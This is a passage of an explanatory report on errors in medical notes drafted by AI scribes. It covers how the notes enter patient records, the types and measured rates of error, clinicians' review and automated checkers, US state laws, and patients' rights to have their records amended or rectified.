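# Correcting errors in medical records written by AI scribes: patients' rights and how they work

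## How an AI-drafted note becomes part of the medical record

An AI scribe is software that records a conversation between a patient and a clinician and drafts the clinical note from it. Health services also call it an ambient scribe or ambient voice technology. The clinician reads the draft, makes any necessary changes and signs it. The signed note then becomes part of the patient's medical record, with the same status as a note the clinician typed.

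Some AI-drafted notes contain mistakes, and patients have a legal right to ask for a correction. In the United States, this right comes from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), and the correction is called an amendment. In the European Union and Britain, it comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version, and the correction is called rectification. Canada and Australia have their own rules. Lawmakers created these rights for records written by people, before AI scribes were in use. How well the rights serve patients with AI-drafted notes depends a good deal on how the note was produced and where the error occurred.

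### From the microphone to the signature

Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe how doctors use an AI scribe at OLVG, the Amsterdam hospital where they practise cardiology. The scribe is built into Epic, the hospital's electronic record system. The doctor opens the patient's chart on the desktop, asks whether the patient minds the computer listening in, and taps a smartphone, which serves only as a microphone. At the end of the visit, the phone uploads the audio, and a draft note appears in the chart 15 to 60 seconds later. The audio is deleted after a week.

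A patient can usually have the recording paused. In the KFF Health News article *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?*, Eric Boose, a family physician at Cleveland Clinic, says patients may ask for a pause at any point, for instance to discuss something sensitive. The draft won't include what they say during the pause unless the clinician types it in.

Two programs turn the recorded conversation into a draft note. Speech recognition produces a transcript and labels who is speaking, a step called diarisation. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, then turns the transcript into a note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI documentation, treats the two steps as separate sources of risk because the tasks differ. A transcript only has to match what people said, while writing a note requires judgment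 about which parts matter clinically, how to arrange them and what to leave out.

The model often draws on more than the transcript. Many products use a template to arrange the note under the clinic's preferred headings. A scribe built into the record system can also use the patient's chart. At OLVG, when a patient mentions a "diuretic", the software can match the word to the documented prescription of furosemide, 20 mg once a day, which a standalone recorder could not do. Meijer and de Jong consider this a clear advantage, and for long medication lists it surely is one. But the note may then include information that nobody mentioned in the conversation, and an old mistake in the medication list can be carried into a new note.

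AI scribes can produce more than the note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for the managers who buy and install these systems, lists transcripts, summaries, referral letters, letters to patients, clinical codes, suggested tasks and entries written straight into the record. One recording can produce several of these at once, so a wrong drug name may appear in the note and in a letter to another hospital, and result in a wrong clinical code, before the patient gets home.

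The clinician then reviews the draft. In *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England holds the clinician accountable for the accuracy of whatever goes into the record. It also calls it good practice to add a line to the finished letter or summary to show that an ambient scribe helped write it. Without that line, a later reader may be unable to tell which sentences a person wrote.

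After review, the text has to get into the record, which is less automatic than the Amsterdam example suggests. Some scribes write directly to the chart, while others require the clinician to copy and paste the text. O'Kane and colleagues list copying and pasting as a separate hazard because a note can end up in the wrong patient's record. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55% of the general practitioners (GPs) who said they currently used a scribe had one integrated into their computer system.

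NHS England suggests that organisations can delete both the recording and the transcript once the clinician has signed the note, as HTN reported in *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). Deleting them protects patients' privacy, but it can leave the signed note as the only account of the conversation apart from what the patient and clinician remember.

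### Where the errors come in

The first errors arise in speech recognition. A *misheard word* is a word in the transcript that differs from the one spoken. Meijer and de Jong saw the stomach drug *pantoprazole* transcribed as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". A clinician is unlikely to sign a note with such an obvious error, so errors that still make sense are more dangerous. O'Kane and colleagues give the example of dental notation, where "LR6" and "LL6" differ by one similar-sounding letter but refer to molars on opposite sides of the jaw. Background noise and people talking over one another make these errors more likely.

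A *lost negation* is a dropped "not" or "no" that reverses the meaning of a statement. Derksen and colleagues cite clinicians whose scribes confused "did" with "did not". Patients also answer many questions with sounds such as "mm-hm" or "uh-uh", which O'Kane and colleagues report that speech recognition often garbles or skips. A patient who says "uh-uh" when asked about chest pain may end up with a note that records chest pain or doesn't mention it. The language model can also lose a negation later, when it condenses a long exchange into a short line.

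*Wrong attribution* means the note credits a statement or fact to the wrong person. Suppose a daughter mentions that she takes warfarin, and the note says her father takes it. The error often starts when the software labels the speakers in the transcript, and a third person in the room makes a mistake more likely.

The language model is the main source of the remaining two types. An *omission* is something said or decided in the consultation that matters for care but is missing from the note. For example, a doctor tells a parent to bring the child back if the fever lasts more than three days, and the note doesn't include this advice. Leaving out something irrelevant to care, such as a remark about the traffic, is not an error. Speech recognition can also cause an omission if it drops the sentence before the model receives it.

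A *fabrication*, which researchers and vendors usually call a hallucination, is content that nothing in the consultation supports. Cullen (2026), in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?*, gives the example of a doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking and then finds a note that the patient was advised to avoid house fires. O'Kane and colleagues warn of drafts that add examination findings, diagnoses or a record of consent. Most fabrications come from the language model, though some speech recognition systems also insert words that nobody spoke.

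Some errors do not fit neatly into one type. Meijer and de Jong found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft. The patient had been describing their cancer history, but the draft presented chemotherapy as the cardiologist's advice. This could be called wrong attribution or fabrication. Researchers also classify errors differently. The College of Family Physicians of Canada, in *Leveraging AI Scribes to Support Family Doctors*, sorts them into omissions, factual inaccuracies and hallucinations. O'Kane and colleagues use only omissions and hallucinations for errors in the drafted note, so a missing "not" has no obvious category. Both find omissions the most common, but their counts are not directly comparable.

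### What the record is for, and why wrong entries stay in it

A medical record is primarily for patient care. The next clinician, who may never have met the patient, relies on it for diagnoses, allergies, medicines and plans. It also supports billing, because insurers, especially in the United States, pay according to codes that the notes have to justify. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who had adopted scribes with physicians who had not on revenue and on how often insurers refused their claims. Life and disability insurers may ask for records before they sell a policy or pay out on one. Courts and benefits tribunals use them as evidence, often years later, when nobody remembers the visit.

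Because of these uses, record-keepers generally correct a signed note by adding the right words and leaving the wrong ones in place, which surprises many patients. For example, suppose a patient says "I'm not allergic to penicillin", but the signed note lists a penicillin allergy. A week later another doctor reads the note and prescribes a second-choice antibiotic, which causes a bad reaction. If someone then erased the allergy, the second doctor's decision would look inexplicable, and the patient would lose the proof that a false entry led to the harm. A record that staff could rewrite without leaving a trace would also be of little use to either side in court.

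The same penicillin error can be put right in several ways, depending mainly on when someone notices it.

A *correction before signature* is the simplest kind. The doctor spots the false allergy in the draft, deletes it and signs the note. It never enters the record, so there is nothing to preserve and nobody to notify, and the patient usually never learns of it.

After signing the note, the doctor can write an *addendum*, a dated addition that leaves the original text in place. For example, it might read, "The entry of 2 March is wrong. The patient has no penicillin allergy." Clinicians often write addenda on their own initiative, both to correct mistakes and to add late test results. Because the original text remains, a hurried reader may see the error and miss the correction.

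In American law, an *amendment* is a change or addition to a health record made at the patient's request. It may look exactly like an addendum in the chart, but the procedure differs because the organisation that holds the record must answer the request and give reasons if it refuses. The GDPR gives patients a comparable right, called rectification, to have inaccurate data corrected or incomplete data completed.

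*Deletion* removes the text from the record. Patients who complain often want this remedy, but it is the one record-keepers are most reluctant to grant. The strongest case for it is a note filed under the wrong patient, since the text was never about that person. Even then, many record systems keep a copy and only hide the entry from ordinary view. A patient who asks for the penicillin error to be deleted will more likely receive an addendum, and may take that for a refusal even though the mistake has been dealt with.

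### How widely clinicians use AI scribes

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of US physicians said in early 2026 that they used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. That category is broader than scribes, but Doximity, a physicians' network that sells its own scribe, put the figure for ambient listening and scribes alone at 29%.

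The figures for England are less settled. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 British GPs in September and October 2025, 88% of them in England, and found that 40% were current users. *Ambient AI in primary care*, which surveyed 1,003 British GPs weeks earlier, found that 14% were. The two teams recruited through different online panels, which may explain some of the gap. Both figures are more than a year old.

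The College of Family Physicians of Canada cites a 2026 national survey in which 28% of physicians used an AI scribe. Canada Health Infoway (2026), the federally funded digital health agency, recorded more than 1.22 million AI-assisted visits in its national programme in February 2026, five times the figure for June 2025.

In Australia, 40% of respondents to a GP college poll in November 2025 reported AI scribe use (Wisbey, *GPs' AI scribe use doubles in one year*, 2025). But the poll asked about use "in your general practice", so GPs could say yes even if only a colleague used one. When The Medical Republic asked 1,535 GPs whether they personally used a scribe for consulting, 18.7% said yes (*How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?*, 2026).

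### The tasks in order

The clinician has the first chance to catch an error in an AI-drafted note, before signing it. After that, it is usually up to the patient or another clinician to notice the mistake. A patient who finds one has to request a correction from the organisation that holds the record, in a form that the law requires it to answer. The organisation then has to decide whether the note is wrong, and it may no longer have the recording. If it agrees, it also has to correct the copies, because the same sentence may by then be in a referral letter, an insurer's file or another hospital's system. Without waiting for a complaint, auditors also compare a sample of notes with what happened in the consultations and look for recurring errors, including those that no patient has reported.

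## How often AI-drafted notes are wrong

Published estimates of the share of AI-drafted notes that contain an error range from 6% to 97%. The products differ, but much of that range comes from differences in what reviewers counted as an error. Almost all the estimates are for drafts that no clinician has corrected yet, so they are a poor guide to how many errors end up in patients' records.

### An audit of three scribes

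For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 drafts. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British primary care clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were American outpatient encounters. The team wrote the other 40, including 30 with planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. None of the consultations involved real patients.

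An AI model searched each draft twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to review. Two AI models from different companies then checked each of these against the full transcript, with instructions to reject any they could defend rejecting. A third model settled disagreements. This review upheld 618 findings in 177 drafts, or 31.3% of all drafts (95% confidence interval, 27.0% to 35.6%). Because different searches sometimes found the same mistake, the team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

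One product made errors in 21% of its drafts, and the other two in just over 40%. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them, partly because the first product received a written transcript while the others worked from audio. Drafts based on the British recordings had errors in 43% of cases, compared with fewer than 20% for the consultations the team wrote, so the planted details did not inflate the overall figure. That figure would have been different with another mix of consultations.

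Many scribes used in clinics have access to the patient's record, but none of the three products tested did. A record would normally supply the patient's name and sex, and the date of the visit would help work out when symptoms began. Excluding these two types of error, the share of drafts with an error falls to 24.8%. This figure still can't be used to predict the error rate of scribes built into a record system, because a linked record can carry old mistakes into a new note, which this test could not measure.

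The table shows the six largest groups of errors, along with a small group that the team could not place in any existing classification.

| Error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | The clinician prescribes up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the draft gives half that dose |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | The patient's name is inaudible, and the draft calls them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug |
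| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The clinician suggests gastroenteritis, and the draft contains only the advice that followed |
| Vague time turned into a date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes 9 August 2026 |
| Examination recorded for a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | What the patient described by telephone appears as the clinician's own findings |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing that the patient still has to book appears as performed that day |
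| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | The clinician suggests a thumb splint, changes it to a wrist brace, and the draft records the splint as applied |

Some of these errors could quickly harm patients. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and one draft recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that draft might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

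Mishearing is a less plausible explanation for the invented examinations. On one telephone call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the draft included an examination section describing the patient's rash. Two of the three products made this type of error. The thumb splint error was different because the clinician did suggest a splint before abandoning the idea, and two products treated that suggestion as the final decision. All 11 findings came from a single consultation, so they show that these errors can happen but not how common they are.

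Doctors using scribes with real patients describe problems similar to those found in staged consultations, which are tidier than real ones. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), physicians reported fabricated or distorted diagnoses, examination findings and medication recommendations, and wrong entries about immunisations.

### Why the same notes can have very different error rates

Fox and colleagues also tested their method by having one of the AI reviewers reassess 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the drafts under a different instruction. Originally, the reviewer had to reject a possible error if it had any defensible reason to. Now it had to keep anything a reasonable reader would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, the drafts and the transcripts stayed the same.

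The reviewer upheld 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of drafts with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

Reviewers can disagree about whether text under the wrong heading is an error. Suppose a draft mentions a patient's blood thinner under social history but leaves it out of the medication list. A reviewer who is strict about what counts as an error can argue that the information is in the note, while a lenient one will want it moved because the next doctor may read only the list. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of the possible errors of this kind, and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

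The measured error rate also depends on which model reviews the drafts. When the other company's model reviewed them alone with the same strict instruction, it found errors in 54.8% of the drafts, about twice as many as the first model.

No agreed standard establishes which figure is correct. Some evidence suggests that clinicians are closer to the lenient end. Two clinicians reviewed 13 possible errors that the strict panel had rated important and then rejected. Without knowing which items these were, they judged all 13 to be genuine errors. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they were shown in total, so they may simply have been inclined to agree that a flagged error was an error.

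Two studies by scribe vendors, which Fox and colleagues cite, also found that error rates depended on how the notes were judged. Vachhani and colleagues found problems in 35.2% of notes, but in 9.1% when they counted reasonable clinical inferences as supported by the conversation. Bergman and colleagues reported errors in 24.4% of their company's notes when an automated reviewer checked them and in 6.2% when clinicians did.

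An error rate therefore means little without the instructions used to count the errors. If one supplier reports 6% and another reports 30%, a hospital can't tell which product is better, and the two figures could even describe the same set of notes. Reviewing both products under the same instructions is safer, though the ranking can still depend on which instructions are used. In the Fox audit, two of the three scribes swapped places in the ranking by share of possible errors upheld when the lenient instruction replaced the strict one.

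The standard also affects which errors look most common. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this audit, but between 54% and 86% in the earlier studies the team compared it with. A reviewer can check a possible fabrication by searching the transcript for it. To confirm an omission, the reviewer must also judge that the missing fact belonged in the note, which gives a strict reviewer more room to reject it. The panel upheld 24.6% of the possible fabrications and only 6.1% of the possible omissions. The team examined 40 of the rejected omissions and found that the panel had rejected ten because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

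AI reviewers may also struggle to notice what a note lacks. Fox and colleagues summarise the result of their companion paper on this problem, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), as close to chance. The low share of omissions in the audit is therefore weak evidence against the earlier finding that omissions are the most common error. Counting notes instead of errors brings the results much closer. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of drafts, and physicians checking their own drafts in California found omissions in 18%.

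### What physicians find in their own drafts

The Californian figure comes from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, produced 7,545 notes with a scribe. They rated 356 of the drafts themselves, usually on the day of the visit. They had been in the room, unlike the reviewers in the Fox audit, so they could notice mistakes that a transcript would not reveal.

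They found omissions in 64 drafts (18%), fabrications in 41 (11.5%) and real information that the scribe had included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person in 33 (9.3%). Four drafts showed bias. About two-thirds of the drafts raised no concerns. The remaining third is close to the 31.3% in the Fox audit, but the two teams used such different methods that the match may be a coincidence.

The physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 for negligible risk to 5 for serious and imminent harm. Most errors scored between 1 and 3. For example, a draft with a level 2 error listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, and one with a level 3 error wrongly listed the patient as taking methadone. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, had an error at level 4 or 5. One of these included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had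 not proposed. Another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained an error at one of the two highest severity levels. They may not have been typical, because the physicians were volunteers and most rated fewer drafts than the team had asked for. The physicians also relied on memory and their own judgment of severity, and a doctor who has forgotten a remark will not notice that it is missing. The software is more than two years old, so the results are more useful for showing the kinds and severity of errors than for estimating how often current products make them.

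A pilot in Hawaii had more favorable results but used a different measure. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to rate the accuracy of 494 drafts on a five-point scale. The clinicians gave 86.6% of them one of the top two scores and 2.4% the lowest. These are satisfaction ratings, so a long draft with one wrong dose could reasonably earn four out of five, even though the error would matter to the patient.

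### Tests of products on sale in Canada

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested AI scribes during the process that led to the approval of 20 suppliers. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviews these tests. Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two simulated consultations. The bidders produced the notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations then assessed the notes.

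All 20 approved products made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made up content, including blood tests nobody had ordered and the finding "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations.

These figures count products rather than notes, so 12 out of 20 does not mean that 60% of notes from Ontario's scribes contain the wrong drug. One awkward drug name in one recording could have caused the error in all 12 products. Two recordings are enough to show that a type of error is widespread among suppliers, but far too few to estimate how often each product makes it.

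The low weight given to accuracy in scoring bids is more troubling than the errors themselves. Bidders could earn up to 530 points and needed 371 for approval. Note accuracy was worth at most 20 points, or 4% of the total, while a business presence in Ontario was worth up to 159. There was no minimum score for accuracy, so a supplier could get zero for it and still qualify. Approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum thresholds in future purchases of AI systems, but rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias controls more weight.

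The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had occurred during testing, not in doctors' practices, and that practitioners would always review the notes. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, answered that her own doctor had recently used a scribe during her visit, CHCH reported in *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. The errors did come from testing, but health providers had been able to buy from these suppliers under the purchasing arrangement since April 2025. Crawford's defence therefore depends on clinicians' review of the notes, which the procurement test did not examine.

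An earlier Canadian comparison was more favourable to the products. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played four recorded primary care consultations to six scribes and rated all their notes good or excellent. However, none of the scribes was consistently free of errors, and all left out essential information in at least one note. Three put information in the wrong section, for example under examination findings when there had been no physical examination. When a third person joined the conversation, two attributed that person's statements to the patient. One recorded a "Colles fracture", a type of broken wrist, as a "dog fracture".

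Ha and colleagues found no wrong drug names, in sharp contrast to Ontario's later test. Their recordings, which came from a public website for family medicine exams, may have been easier. The team acknowledges that suppliers could have trained their products on similar material.

### Are notes written by people better?

An error rate for AI drafts is hard to judge without knowing how often the notes they replace are wrong, since doctors also forget things, mishear patients and copy old text. Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison, but a few other studies rated human and AI notes of the same visits.

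*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI notes with physicians' notes for 97 recorded visits. The recordings came from the database of Suki, a scribe company that employed some of the team. The physicians had not been at the visits and wrote their notes from the recordings. Specialists then rated both sets of notes without knowing which were AI-generated. They found fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, while the physicians' notes were shorter and slightly more accurate. Overall, the specialists preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's note 39%.

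The 20% figure is surprisingly high for physicians who could replay the recording. It may partly reflect a broad definition of fabrication, which would inflate the 31% figure too. The difference between the two figures is more informative than either one alone.

The US Veterans Health Administration found a much wider gap. Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared notes from 11 AI scribes with notes written by people for five simulated cases. According to Federal Practitioner, the human notes scored higher in every case and on every aspect of quality, including accuracy. In the worst case, a patient with back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. That recording had background noise, according to epocrates. However, the human writers had an advantage because they were not working in a real clinic with the next patient waiting.

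By contrast, AI notes scored higher overall than clinicians' notes in a small outpatient trial that used notes from ordinary practice. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each with one AI note and one clinician's note for the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, mostly because the AI notes were more complete and better organised. The clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate, scoring 4.83 out of 5 compared with 4.67 for the AI notes.

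People scored higher than AI on accuracy in all three comparisons, though only slightly in two, and the results for completeness were mixed. One plausible reason is that busy clinicians keep their notes short, which a scribe has no reason to do. Eighteen pairs of notes are too few to establish this, and the scores are rough. All three studies used versions of the same rating scale, and Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores on that scale barely correlated.

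Some American hospitals employ human scribes to take notes during visits. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a study of 710 emergency visits in which notes by AI and human scribes were similar in quality for adults, but the AI notes were worse for children.

### From the draft to the signed note

Patients can only ask to correct what is in the record, so the figure that matters to them is the share of signed notes with an error. Hardly anyone has measured it. Taylor Anderson, a physician who led an earlier comparison of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that there was no current research on "the postediting note that would actually go into the chart". Fox and colleagues also did not measure which errors a clinician would have caught before signing.

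The closest substitute for an error rate is how much of a draft clinicians change. At Davis, data from the scribe's vendor showed that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words across 960 notes and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, while another changed 69.3%. In Hawaii, clinicians reported that 21.1% of the drafts needed no editing.

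The amount a doctor edits a draft doesn't reliably show how many errors it contained. The doctor might sign a draft without reading it, or edit it heavily and still miss a wrong dose. Many edits also have nothing to do with mistakes. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians who replaced parts of a draft more often added expressions of uncertainty than removed them. Changing "has" to "may have" can be appropriate even when the scribe misheard nothing.

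Clinicians do catch some serious errors. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, they described removing a spouse's transplant that had been recorded as part of a patient's history, and a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy orders that the scribe had picked up when a nurse came in. But the proportion they catch is unknown. The Davis figures imply roughly 400 serious errors over two months. If the physicians caught nine in ten, about 40 notes with a serious error would have entered the record. If they caught half, about 200 would have. The Davis study can't show which figure is closer, because it did not check the signed notes.

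### Errors a patient could recognise

Many of the errors in these studies concern things the patient knows best, such as their name and sex, which medicines they take and whether anyone examined them. Patients would also notice some mistakes that look normal in a medical note and that a doctor might easily miss. In the Fox audit, one draft listed a grandmother's cancer as the mother's, and another recorded a patient with inflamed knees as having denied any swelling or redness.

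Technical errors are harder for patients to spot. One Davis draft recorded an ovarian adenoma instead of a thecoma or fibroma. Another confused an electrocardiogram, which traces the heart's electrical activity, with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan. In the Fox audit, a draft changed a diabetes test result from 7.7% to 7.0%. A patient who follows their own results might catch that, but many would not. Errors in drug names fall in between. A patient who left with a skin cream called Cetraben has a fair chance of noticing that the note lists cetirizine, an allergy tablet.

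Omissions are difficult in another way, because the patient has to remember what the doctor said and notice that it is missing from the note. A missing diagnosis may stand out, since it is often the reason for the visit, but a missing instruction about when to seek urgent help is easier to overlook, especially if the patient has since recovered.

Patients who need an interpreter are at a particular disadvantage because an AI scribe can copy the interpreter's mistakes into the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreting errors, and they carried 11 and 12 of them into the note. Of the ten errors that misreported the patient's own words, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. Such a note can match the English half of the conversation and still be wrong about what the patient said.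 The patient may be the only person who could notice the error, but may not be able to read the note.

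## Checking the draft before it is signed

The clinician who held the consultation is usually the only person who can catch an error in the draft before it enters the record. Health services rely heavily on that clinician's review. Three US states have recently passed laws that touch on AI documentation, but only Rhode Island's clearly requires someone to check an ordinary AI-drafted visit note.

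### What three states require

Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act* (2026), healthcare providers and facilities that use AI to document in-person or telehealth visits must notify patients of that use and "review the AI-generated documentation for accuracy after the visit". The quotation comes from the legal blog Data Protection Report, which prints the final wording of the main section. The original bill required only the notice, and legislators later added the review. The law took effect in June 2026, on the 16th according to the blog and on the 22nd according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026).

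The 43-word section leaves a good deal open. "After the visit" sets no deadline, so a doctor who checks the note a month later has arguably complied. The section doesn't require the review to happen before the note is signed, or the reviewer to be the clinician who was in the room. It also doesn't specify whether the reviewer should consult the recording or transcript or can rely on memory, and it sets no penalty for skipping the review. Senator Pamela Lauria, one of the sponsors, said in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026) that patients would be able to opt out, but the section doesn't give them that right.

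Texas has stronger enforcement but a narrower rule. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI "for diagnostic purposes" if they act within the scope of their licence and no other law prohibits the use. Those purposes include recommending a diagnosis or a course of treatment based on the patient's record. Practitioners must review all records created with AI, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell patients about the diagnostic use.

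The review requirement is a condition for using AI diagnostically, so it may not cover every AI-drafted note. Read on its own, it seems to cover them all, and the law firm Baker Donelson describes it that way in *AI Governance in Health Care*. A scribe that only writes up what the doctor and patient said is arguably outside the requirement, while one that also suggests a diagnosis or treatment is probably covered. The same product may therefore be covered or not, depending on which features the clinic has switched on. A separate Texas law, H.B. 149, requires providers to disclose whenever they use AI in a health care service or treatment, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025).

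Texas agencies must investigate any credible allegation that someone has broken S.B. 1188. After three violations, a licensing agency can suspend or revoke a practitioner's licence. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one.

The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 649* (2026), in force since August 2026, regulates the recording of appointments but does not require anyone to check the AI-generated note. Licensed professionals must tell the patient aloud before they record any part of an appointment for AI to transcribe. The final version requires only this disclosure, whereas the original bill would have required the patient's consent, according to the law firm AGG's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters*. A licensing board can discipline a professional who breaks the rule. The Louisiana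 Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 649 (HB 475)* (2026) adds that the professional is immune from civil liability except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

A Louisiana doctor who discloses the scribe and then signs the draft without reading it has therefore complied with Act 649. Other professional rules still apply, and in practice the duty to review comes mainly from the signature. Meijer and de Jong write that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed", and NHS England takes the same position in its guidance. This makes clinicians accountable but leaves them to decide whether to read every line, when to open the transcript and how long to spend. Baker Donelson advises health organisations to add verification steps and random audits for scribe notes, but this is a law firm's advice and is not binding.

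A signature can't show whether the doctor read the note. If the draft was accurate, the signed record is the same whether the doctor reviewed it carefully or not at all.

### Do doctors catch the errors?

The most direct test used replies to patients' messages, which some American clinics also draft with AI. In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care doctors worked through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a factual error or a harmful omission. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error, and on average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error.

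Doctors might catch more errors in visit notes, because after 15 minutes with a patient they remember things that a doctor answering a written message never knew. But notes are usually longer than messages, and many doctors finish them in the evening, after seeing other patients. The experiment also included only four faulty drafts. It gives reason to worry about human review, but not a reliable estimate of how many errors get past doctors who use scribes.

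Still, it makes the optimistic assumptions harder to accept. If the Davis physicians caught only a third of the roughly 400 serious errors in their drafts, about 270 would have entered the record.

Doctors may catch more errors when they can compare the draft with its source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collects published figures for how often human reviewers find errors, which range from about 25% to 92%. The doctors in the message experiment, who had no source document to check against, are near the bottom of that range. However, the studies with the highest figures also used easier tasks, so it's unclear how much the source document helped. Clinicians with a scribe could often open the transcript, but many would not have time to read all of it for every visit.

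*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and check it too little. Baker Donelson cites it as one reason clinicians often fail to notice or correct AI errors in documentation. The message experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because doctors might miss just as many errors in a colleague's draft.

Scribes could also affect the memory that clinicians rely on to check the draft. In interviews for *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, participants worried that an AI summary might anchor a clinician's thinking. One scribe in the study wrongly described a patient as "euphoric", and a psychiatrist who reads that may start to remember the patient that way. The study did not measure whether this happens. Participants also thought a scribe could remind clinicians of assessments they had forgotten,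 such as a risk assessment.

The problem could grow as clinicians get used to drafts that are usually right. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, Danielle Bitterman, who studies AI-drafted messages, calls human review essential but "[not] a single solution." She warns that growing reliance on language models could lead clinicians to miss harmful errors.

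### Why omissions are hard to see

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A doctor who sees methadone listed in the draft can question whether the patient takes it. But if the draft leaves out an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, the doctor has to remember the allergy without a prompt and notice that it is missing.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that doctors in the message experiment caught between a quarter and a third of each type of error, although one would expect them to miss more omissions than false statements. Four errors are too few to rule out a difference, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that doctors are good at catching false statements and bad only at catching omissions.

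Repetition within a note makes some omissions even harder to spot. In the corrected notes that the same team prepared for its tests, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. For example, a draft may mention an allergy in the treatment plan but leave it out of the allergy list. A doctor who reads the whole note will see the allergy and may not notice that it is missing from the list, but the next doctor may look only at the list.

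### Software that checks the draft

An automated checker is a second AI model that reads the transcript and the draft and flags possible errors. Checkers are already good at verifying the statements a text contains. Fox and colleagues cite a test by Chung and colleagues in which an AI checker with access to patients' records agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays.

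LLM checkers are much worse at catching omissions than added or altered facts. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the team behind the Fox audit made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. They removed a fact from one note in 298 of the pairs, and added or altered a fact in one note in the other 202. They then measured how often a checker scored the flawed note lower than the intact one, counting ties as half, so that guessing would produce 50%. Eight versions of an ordinary checker scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% on omissions.

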